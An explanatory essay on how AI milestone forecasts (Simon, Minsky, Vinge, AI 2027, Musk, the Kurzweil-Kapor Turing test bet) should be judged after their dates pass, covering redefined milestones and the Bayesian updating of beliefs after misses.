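# How forecasters respond when predicted AI milestone dates pass

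## How an AI forecast fails and what its makers can do next

People have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would reach various milestones since the field began in the 1950s. Researchers, company heads and writers have named years by which a computer would hold the world chess title, do any job a person can do, or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Many of those years have passed without the milestone being reached. When that happens, the quality of the forecast and the forecaster's later conduct are separate questions, and judging either fairly starts with the forecast's original wording.

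The best-known early forecast comes from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a speech that Herbert Simon gave in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the speech's four predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of forecasts from the 1960s. The later dates come from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and two statements by Elon Musk quoted in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026).

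| Who | When | What | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, AI pioneers | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Unmet |
| I. J. Good, mathematician | 1962 | Machines design better machines and science takes off | 1978 | Unmet |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Unmet by the 1990s |
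| Vinge, mathematician and novelist | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the outside | Open until 2030 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Missed, in Marcus's judgement |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecasters | April 2025 | AI automates coding, then becomes superintelligent | 2027, as the likeliest year | Due |

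Longer lists circulate online, such as Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), which has 44 claims by 30 people. These lists help a reader find a forecast but are too unreliable for grading one. One of them, Boys Who Cried AI, marks Vinge's forecast as closed in 2023, although Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It dates Simon's remark about "any work" to 1965, where Muehlhauser gives 1960, which makes the deadline five years later. It also attributes to Minsky a 1970 magazine quotation that he said the journalist had made up.

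Any list of lapsed dates also underrepresents forecasts that were too pessimistic, because a date set too far in the future does not lapse. Keenable found only two among 44 claims and could hardly have found many more. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the order of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, the survey's median was almost three decades too late, an error that a list of lapsed dates would never include.

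### The forms a forecast takes

Simon and Newell's chess prediction had a fixed date, no probability, and only one condition (that the rules not bar computers from competing), so anyone could check it in 1967.

A forecast can include a percentage without stating how confident the forecaster is. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites Alan Turing's estimate of a 30% pass rate by 2000 on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The 30% is how often a machine would pass the test, and it does not measure Turing's confidence that machines would reach that rate by 2000.

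Some forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. In 2018, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. He entered it on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. Such sites give each question resolution criteria, which are written conditions for judging whether a forecast came true. Without them, two people can agree on every fact about a new AI system and still disagree about whether the forecast has failed.

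A full distribution spreads the forecaster's probability over all future years, with some left for "never". Few people write one down unprompted, so researchers build them from a few survey answers. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half the AI researchers gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The group fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey.

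In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The choice of question matters more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. Different framings of a single definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2047" therefore omits most of what someone would need to judge the forecast later.

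A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. Armstrong and colleagues treat scenarios as conditional predictions that if certain things happen, certain others will follow. *AI 2027* also gives dates, from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence in 2027, so readers can grade it piece by piece. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

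Some forecasts are a company's promises about its own product. A chief executive who names such a date partly controls the outcome, and may profit from being believed whether or not the product arrives. It is often hard to tell whether the date is an expectation or a target. Keenable concedes that executives' stated goals are harder to falsify than a dated robotaxi launch, but grades some of them anyway.

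### Median, mode and the miss that is not an error

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years and "never". The modal year, which is the most likely single year, is 2027. The median date, by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030, because the total probability is 45% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030.

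A forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year for AGI while giving it only a 20% chance. If the year ends without AGI, that is the outcome the forecaster considered 80% likely. Of ten unrelated, well-judged forecasts at 20% each, about eight should miss. Only a series of resolved forecasts can show whether the events a person rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

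Forecasts given as probabilities can still be wrong. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, and now calls that estimate woefully off. One such miss can be bad luck, but a forecaster who keeps giving 7% to things that then happen has a mistaken view of the world.

Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can also make a retreat look larger than it was. *AI 2027* was named for its authors' modal year, and their medians were later, according to a November 2025 note on its front page. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles had compared an old mode with new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back about two and a half years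 in nine months, from 2028 to December 2030, but he had never held the confident forecast of 2027 that some of the articles implied.

### What forecasters do after a miss

Most responses fall into seven types: open correction, quiet revision, redefinition, explanation, silence, abandonment of the subject, and loss of credibility among outsiders. Some cases combine two or three of these.

An open correction gives the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change in one document. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good example. It moves Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and lists the new data and changed estimates responsible. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines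 Update* (2026) and discussed possible reasons their model had been wrong. However, forecasters known for expecting fast progress lose little by announcing that it is even faster. Kokotajlo's median was moving later in 2025, and the group afterwards published a dated list of his medians back to 2018, which is better evidence of their openness.

When a forecaster changes a date without saying so, someone else has to compare the old forecast with the new one. Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, did this for Musk. In April 2024, Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026, he expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus accuses Musk of pushing the date back without acknowledging it. The dates support this, but the wording supports it less well because the milestone changed too. The second statement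 was also a one-sentence reply on social media, where few people would stop to review their record. Marcus offered a million-dollar bet each time and says he got no answer.

Redefinition means loosening or tightening what counts as reaching the milestone after making the forecast. Unless the forecaster announces the change, readers can detect it only by comparing both versions of the definition. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that its forecasters had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and announced that from then on the dates would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts harder to prove wrong, because a slowdown imposed by governments would no longer count against them. Because the change was announced, readers can discount the forecasts accordingly.

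An explanation admits that the date has passed and gives a reason, and explanations differ most importantly in what they blame. John McCarthy helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying fifty years later that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. McCarthy was faulting the central belief behind the forecast. Forecasters who blame an outside event, or insist that the predicted milestone very nearly happened, do not question that belief. They may still be right, so their explanations need checking before anyone calls them excuses.

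Silence can't be quoted, so a reader has to search the forecaster's later work before alleging it. A forecaster who keeps issuing new dates without mentioning the old one belongs under quiet revision. Abandonment is silence across a whole forecasting community, the people who make, discuss and rely on forecasts of the same thing. It appears as a period with few forecasts. In a collection of 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three were made between 1971 and 1992. He cautions that people with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts, so the gap may partly reflect where the collectors looked.

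Forecasters lose credibility when other people stop trusting them, so the evidence is in those people's budgets, reviews and records of cancelled programmes. For instance, after James Lighthill's critical report on AI research in 1973, the British government ended its support for the work in all but two universities.

### Who forecasts, and what they stand to lose

Academic AI researchers depend on grants and on their colleagues' respect, and the two can conflict. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled in 1982 that when money was scarce the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Futurists, including the close-knit group that formed around mailing lists in the 1990s, may have no grant at risk but often have a reputation tied to one vision of the future. Near dates help AI companies raise capital and recruit staff. They also help safety researchers, who study how advanced AI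 could do harm, persuade governments to act in time, until repeated false alarms ruin their case. Forecasting platforms reward accuracy on questions that resolve, but questions about AGI may stay open for decades. Sarma and colleagues accordingly want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. However, forecasters' motives are a poor guide to their accuracy. By Todd's reckoning, over the eighteen months to October 2026, "superforecasters" with the best records on geopolitical questions badly underestimated AI progress, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders, who have the plainest commercial interest in optimism, overestimated it only slightly.

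### Five questions, in order

The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. What did the forecaster predict? The judge needs the original wording, with its conditions, its probability and any resolution criteria. For Vinge the inquiry stops almost at once, since his own outer limit is 2030.
2. Did it happen by the date? Someone other than the forecaster should decide. When volunteers graded the predictions in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Armstrong and colleagues found the results surprisingly good and Kurzweil's grading of himself very inaccurate.
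3. How much should the miss matter? A flat date that fails costs its author far more than a year that carried a 20% chance.
4. What did the forecaster say afterwards? The seven responses belong here, and only here: a graceful admission does not make a bad forecast better, nor does an evasive one make it worse.
5. How has the date moved over time? Good expected his machine in 1978 when he wrote in 1962, and in about 1994 when he wrote in 1970, so the date receded sixteen years in eight. Kokotajlo's median came forward from roughly 2070 to 2027 between 2018 and 2022, went back to the end of 2030 by January 2026, and has since come forward again.

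## Establishing what was predicted and whether the milestone was moved

Secondhand versions of a forecast often lose its exact words, date, speaker or conditions. To make the original forecast checkable, Armstrong and colleagues say judges should look for the most reasonable version that could prove false, without overstating forecasts they dislike or understating ones they favour.

### Minsky in *Life* magazine, 1970

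In November 1970 the American magazine *Life* ran an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In the article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that Marvin Minsky had told him to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would become a genius a few months after it began to educate itself. By Darrach's account, other researchers thought this was a little optimistic and estimated 15 years.

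This forecast is unusually easy to check, but Minsky may never have made it. He denied saying the words when he saw them in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt Darrach. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, complained that Darrach had described things he never saw, since the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and demonstrated nothing. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

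The case for Minsky also has gaps. Raphael's complaint is about Stanford, and Minsky worked at MIT. In 1961 Minsky had said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", so the quotation exaggerates a view he held. He later recalled believing in 1970 that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

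A fair judge would mark the 1970 line as disputed and grade Minsky on his own 1967 forecast, which also failed but gave him until the 1990s rather than 1978. The judge would also check the original source, even when a careful author has quoted it. In Muehlhauser's transcription, the machine "will be able to" educate itself, but *Life* printed "will begin to". The slip is harmless here, but a similar one in a forecast's date or conditions could change the verdict.

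### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do", but his meaning is less clear. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that Simon was answering an editor's question about whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Simon's sentence begins with "Technologically". In the next, which begins with "Economically", he says that people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure, and face-to-face services.

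Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work should go to whoever gives up the least by doing it. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or make 10 repairs in a day, and a person can process 10 invoices or make 5 repairs. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to make one repair, it could process 10 invoices. The person could process only 2 in the time they need for a repair, so it makes sense to leave repairs to the person.

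Muehlhauser concludes from this context that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI at all, which is probably too generous. As the example shows, people can keep their jobs even if machines are better at everything, so the second sentence does not weaken the first. Simon made one forecast about what machines could do by 1980, which failed, and another about how people and machines would divide the work. Langlois judged in 2002 that the paper's predictions about the division of work had held up remarkably well. Quoting only the forecast about machine capabilities wrongly suggests that Simon expected human workers to become redundant, when he expected them to stay employed.

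### A test for redefinition

Once the wording is settled, a judge can check whether the event happened. This is difficult when people have changed what counts as the event, as carmakers and their critics have with "self-driving". The judge can track such changes with the following procedure.

1. Write down the milestone as the forecaster first stated it.
2. Date every later change, including changes in what people take the milestone to prove.
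3. For each change, ask whether its author announced it, whether the outcome was already known, and whose forecast it helps.

A change to a milestone is most suspicious when a forecaster makes it silently, after the result, to rescue their own forecast, and most trustworthy when they announce it in advance and it makes their own forecast harder to fulfil. Most real cases fall between these extremes.

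AI sceptics accuse optimists of lowering the standard until existing systems meet it, while optimists accuse sceptics of raising it whenever a machine succeeds. Optimists call this the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a computer has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. By his own account, he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, which describes the effect better.

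### Chess

In 1957 Simon predicted a clear-cut event, that a computer would become world chess champion, and nobody has since redefined it. But people changed their view of what the event would prove. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s had believed great chess contained the core of human intellectual behaviour. They thought a machine that mastered chess would therefore have mastered the principles behind everything else.

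In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won its first game against Garry Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

Hofstadter changed his mind just as the machine was succeeding, so an optimist could call this a textbook case of the AI effect. But he publicly gave up his own forecast, and he had a good reason, because Deep Blue played superb chess and could do almost nothing else. If chess had contained the core of intelligence, a machine that good at it should have been good at other things.

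Other people had discounted chess as a sign of intelligence long before Deep Blue won its match in 1997. In the same 1983 passage, Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that the early researchers might have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. They were therefore not moving the milestone in response to Deep Blue's win.

### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, set out to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. His forecast later in the paper was much more modest. He predicted a 30% pass rate by 2000, with the interrogator limited to five minutes.

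People have often treated Turing's forecast as the test's pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, using a threshold of 30% of judges fooled. Treating that figure as the pass mark made the test much easier, which helped the organisers.

The results that convinced many researchers appeared in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decide which was the human. They tested several systems across 1,023 games, instructing some to play an introverted young person who uses slang. With that persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Without it, the rates were 36% and 38%. In later 15-minute games,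 interrogators picked GPT-5 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%.

With the persona, the models met Turing's criterion as it is usually read today, that interrogators do no better than chance. Even without it, they beat the 30% level he had forecast, about 25 years later than he predicted. That level is a weak test, because ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 27% of its five-minute games against the participants recruited online.

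Within two months of the first release, researchers were revising the milestone in different ways. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (April 2025) suggested that the test's historical role as a measure of intelligence was ending. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) kept the test but objected that the models had passed only "a very simple version", in which humans do not perform well. Both changes came after the result, and both help people who doubt that the models are intelligent.

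Jones and Bergen also concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and is not a direct test of intelligence. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures". This reinterpretation also came after the result, but they had evidence for it. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge or reasoning questions Turing had imagined. Far more interrogators relied on small talk, opinions and emotions, and not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Philosophers such as John Searle had also raised the objection by 1980, when no machine was close to passing, arguing that a machine could imitate understanding without having any.

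*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) is a good example of separating a result from its interpretation. Segersven and Henttonen registered in advance their prediction that judges would spot ChatGPT 5.2 in a Finnish-language test, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In the final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The paper reports that the prediction failed and the model passed. It also proposes treating the test as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community, an idea sociologists had been developing for two decades.

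However, a model passes their test if the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly from chance, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. With 36 judges, the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about two in three. These judges did badly, but that is weak evidence that Finns in general cannot tell.

### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

In 2002, before any machine was close to passing the Turing test, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on what would count as a pass. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

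*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives terms far stricter than those of any experiment described above. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the humans. The test is run by a committee with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose together.

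Kurzweil and Kapor also limited their own freedom to change the rules. Both must agree to any change, or the committee must if either is unavailable. A rule can be changed only if it is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last condition could cause trouble if researchers come to agree that the test detects something else.

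They left at least one important detail to the committee. A session has at least three trials, and the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. If each judge independently had a 50% chance of taking the computer for a human, it would convince at least two of three judges in half of all trials. In a session of three trials, it would do so at least once 87.5% of the time, but in all three only 12.5% of the time. The committee's choice could decide the bet, so it should set the required number before the final session.

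Kurzweil had an early chance to claim victory with the chatbot Eugene Goostman, but he didn't take it. The Daily Dot pointed out at the time that the chatbot did not meet the terms because its conversations had lasted only five minutes. Kurzweil published a transcript of his own conversation with the program, found it lacking, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Whatever happens in 2029, he deserves some credit for rejecting an easier standard that would have helped him.

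The models of 2025 and 2026 have not settled the bet either, because fifteen minutes with a member of the public is a much easier test than two hours with a chosen judge. Metaculus forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) have put Kurzweil's chances at 85%. On a separate question about a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, their median date was May 2029.

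### AGI

The chess and Turing test milestones each had an original definition to compare later versions with, but AGI has several definitions, and forecasters often name a year without choosing one.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition had legal force because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the declaration delayed. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had privately agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. They made this change before the outcome, which counts in its favour, but they did not announce it. It also replaced a test of ability with a test of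 earnings, so a narrow but lucrative system could qualify even if a far more capable one did not. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. This takes the decision away from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, but the panel still needs a definition to apply.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes replacing the single threshold for AGI with five levels of performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult, and the top level outperforms everyone. The paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level. On this scale, a forecast of "AGI by 2027" had already come true at the emerging level when the forecaster made it, but could easily fail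 at the competent level. Naming the level in advance removes this ambiguity, so the forecaster can't later choose whichever level makes the forecast correct.

Forecasting platforms write down the conditions for resolving a question, but these may not match its title. One Metaculus question about the first general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and to assemble a model car from instructions. An AI that did all office work better than people but could not control a robot would not count. The title of *AGI When?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, specifies a "high quality" Turing test. When Jones and Bergen's results came out, users had to argue about what "high quality" meant. One thought it required AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human contestants, and interviews lasting hours. The question's author may well have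 intended that, but traders who had pictured an easier test were betting on a different event.

Some prominent people have concluded that the term AGI is no longer worth using. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because companies and individuals defined it differently. Definitions do differ, and he made the change openly. But dropping the term also benefits OpenAI, which has raised money on the promise of AGI, because it makes it harder to show that the company has missed its milestone.

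In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that AGI has become a term of hype and proposes a new "Turing-AGI Test" to check companies' claims. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, an article in *Science* argues that Turing's focus on human-like intelligence still distorts discussion of AGI, and recommends no longer asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person. Ng's test would make future claims easier to check. Dropping the comparison with people may be better science, but it provides no replacement test for existing AGI forecasts.

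### When a new definition is fair

A milestone usually stands in for something harder to observe. In the 1950s, researchers cared about chess because they thought it would reveal general intelligence, and reaching the milestone was the best way to find out whether they were right. Deep Blue reached it without being generally intelligent. When a machine reaches a milestone but clearly lacks what the milestone was supposed to indicate, people should change the milestone.

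But learning that a milestone measured the wrong thing doesn't change whether a machine reached it. A 2015 forecast that a machine would pass a five-minute Turing test by 2025 was right, even if the pass proves less about intelligence than the forecaster hoped. Anyone who said that no machine could ever pass was wrong, and objecting afterward that the test was never any good doesn't change that. An optimist who took the pass as proof of AGI would make the opposite mistake, by assuming that reaching the milestone shows it measured the right thing.

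Sceptics who reject a milestone should also say, before the next system appears, what would change their minds. Revising their criteria once after a surprising result is ordinary learning. But if they revise them after every result, and each revision protects the same conclusion, no achievement could count against their view, and optimists are right to complain. The same criticism applies to an optimist who finds, whenever a predicted date arrives, that the existing system already meets some definition of AGI.

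## Calculating how far a missed date should change a belief

A missed date is evidence against the view behind the forecast, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much to lower confidence in that view. Applying it requires knowing how plausible each competing view was beforehand and how likely a miss was under each one.

Suppose two models of AI progress seem equally plausible. The first implies a 40% chance that some milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, and the second implies 5%. Imagine 200 possible worlds, with the first model correct in 100 and the second correct in the other 100. If 2030 ends without the milestone, we can rule out the worlds where it arrived on time, which leaves 60 of the first model's worlds and 95 of the second's. The first model is correct in 60 of the remaining 155, so its probability has fallen from 50% to about 39%. If it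 had implied a 95% chance, only 5 of its worlds would remain alongside the second model's 95, and its probability would have fallen to 5%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A miss had a 60% chance under the first model and a 95% chance under the second, so the judge multiplies the prior odds on the first model by 60/95, or 0.63. Even odds become 0.63 to 1, which is 39% again. Someone who started at nine to one in favour of the first model, or 90%, ends at 5.7 to 1, or 85%. Forecasters who stay confident after a miss may have taken it into account but started out more confident than their critics.

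The result also depends on the rival model. If the second model had also implied 40%, the miss would not have favored either one. Calculating how much a miss discredits a forecaster requires a specific alternative view for comparison.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people change their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters are similar, they will change their beliefs too much after one quiet year and too little when a milestone they had thought nearly certain fails to arrive on time.

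### Repeated misses

If one forecaster says every January that the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving that year, and a rival says 10%, then each miss had a 20% chance under the first view and a 90% chance under the second. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the first view by two ninths. If the odds start even, the probability that the first view is right falls to 18% after one miss, 5% after two and 1% after three.

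The last figure treats the three misses as independent. If a single unforeseen obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, blocked the milestone for all three years, the second and third misses add little evidence, and the figure should be closer to 18%. But by the second January the forecaster could have learned about the obstacle and lowered the 80%, so this explanation gets weaker with each miss.

A good forecaster can admit a missed date without immediately giving up the belief behind it. In *Update Yourself Incrementally*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that supposedly lands heads 95% of the time. A tail should lower confidence in that claim a little, and if the claim is true, heads will soon restore it. A commenter on the essay compares this claim with the claim that the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 1.9, and each tail multiplies them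 by 0.1. Four heads therefore more than make up for one tail, and a coin with this bias lands heads nineteen times for every tail on average. If tails keep coming up, the forecaster should give up the belief.

### What ten empty years do to the date

A miss also changes when a forecaster should expect the event. For example, three forecasters might all give a median of ten years from now, and ten years might then pass without the milestone.

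The first forecaster was certain that the milestone would arrive within twenty years and thought every moment in that period equally likely. Ten of those years remain, so the forecaster's new median is five years away.

The second gives every year the same chance, about 6.7%. If the forecaster is already certain of that figure, ten years without the milestone are no reason to change it, so the median is still ten years away.

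The third forecaster also believes in a constant yearly chance but doesn't know what it is. Each year without the milestone makes the higher values less credible. In one simple version, the probability that the milestone has still not arrived after *t* years is 10/(10 + *t*). This is one half after ten years and one quarter after thirty, so a forecaster who has already waited ten years should see a 50% chance that the milestone arrives within the next twenty.

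The slip rate is the number of years a predicted date moves later for each calendar year that passes. A slip rate of 1 means the predicted date stays the same number of years away.

| Belief at the start | Median wait at the start | Median wait after ten empty years | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over twenty years | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Constant, known yearly chance | 10 years | 10 years | 1 |
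| Constant, unknown yearly chance | 10 years | 20 years | 2 |

The common joke that fusion power is "always ten years away" can therefore describe consistent reasoning. But on the second forecaster's view, the chance of fifty years passing without the event is only one in 32, which would make most people doubt their estimate of the yearly chance. Anyone still saying "ten years" by then must have been extremely sure of that estimate from the start.

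Tom Davidson reasoned like the third forecaster in a 2021 report on AGI, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has failed to happen in *N* trials a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Applied to AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the rule would have given absurd chances of AGI: 50% in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, based on how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical problems had taken.

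The effect of failed years also depends on how firmly the forecaster held the original estimate. In Epoch AI's example, someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failed years could end at 1 in 200 if they held the estimate loosely, or at 1 in 110 if they held it firmly. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His method deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were, so the estimate shows what can be learned from failed years alone and is a poor forecast for anyone who has seen the systems of 2026.

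Years without AI also count against some views much more than others. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon worked this out in 2012, in a passage quoted in the notes to the online edition of *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. At 1% a year, such a wait would be unsurprising. The wait is thus strong evidence against a high constant yearly chance, but it hardly helps in choosing between expected waits of 200 and two million years.

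### Less hope overall, more hope for next year

All three forecasters assumed the milestone would eventually arrive. Falk and colleagues studied searches for something that may not be there. In their main problem, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After the searcher opens four drawers and finds nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

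Falk and colleagues gave this problem, or a similar one about a late bus, to 61 students. None of the students asked for numbers got them all right. Only 12 students saw that the first chance falls while the second rises. About two-thirds of the answers kept one of the two chances fixed.

If the drawers are years, a forecaster who gave a milestone an 80% chance of arriving within eight years, spread evenly, should revise two estimates after four empty years. The chance that it arrives within the eight years should fall, and the chance that it arrives in the next year should be higher than it was for any earlier year. *Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this calculation answers a common way of mocking past technology forecasts. The defence works only for forecasters who lower the overall figure. Those who stay at 80% while pointing to next year's better odds are making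 the same mistake as the students.

### Which belief takes the blame

A forecast usually depends on more than one belief. A researcher may have a core theory that a certain method leads to human-level AI, and may also need an auxiliary assumption, such as steady funding, to predict a date. If the date passes without human-level AI, either the theory or the assumption could be wrong.

Suppose the researcher gives the theory a 90% chance of being true and steady funding a 60% chance, and considers the two independent. The milestone will arrive on time if and only if both hold.

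| Possibility | Before the date | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theory right, funding steady | 54% | 0% |
| Theory right, funding fails | 36% | 78% |
| Theory wrong, funding steady | 6% | 13% |
| Theory wrong, funding fails | 4% | 9% |

The miss rules out the first possibility. The other three added up to 46% and must now add up to 100%, so the researcher divides each by 0.46. Confidence in the theory falls only from 90% to 78%, while confidence in steady funding falls from 60% to 13%.

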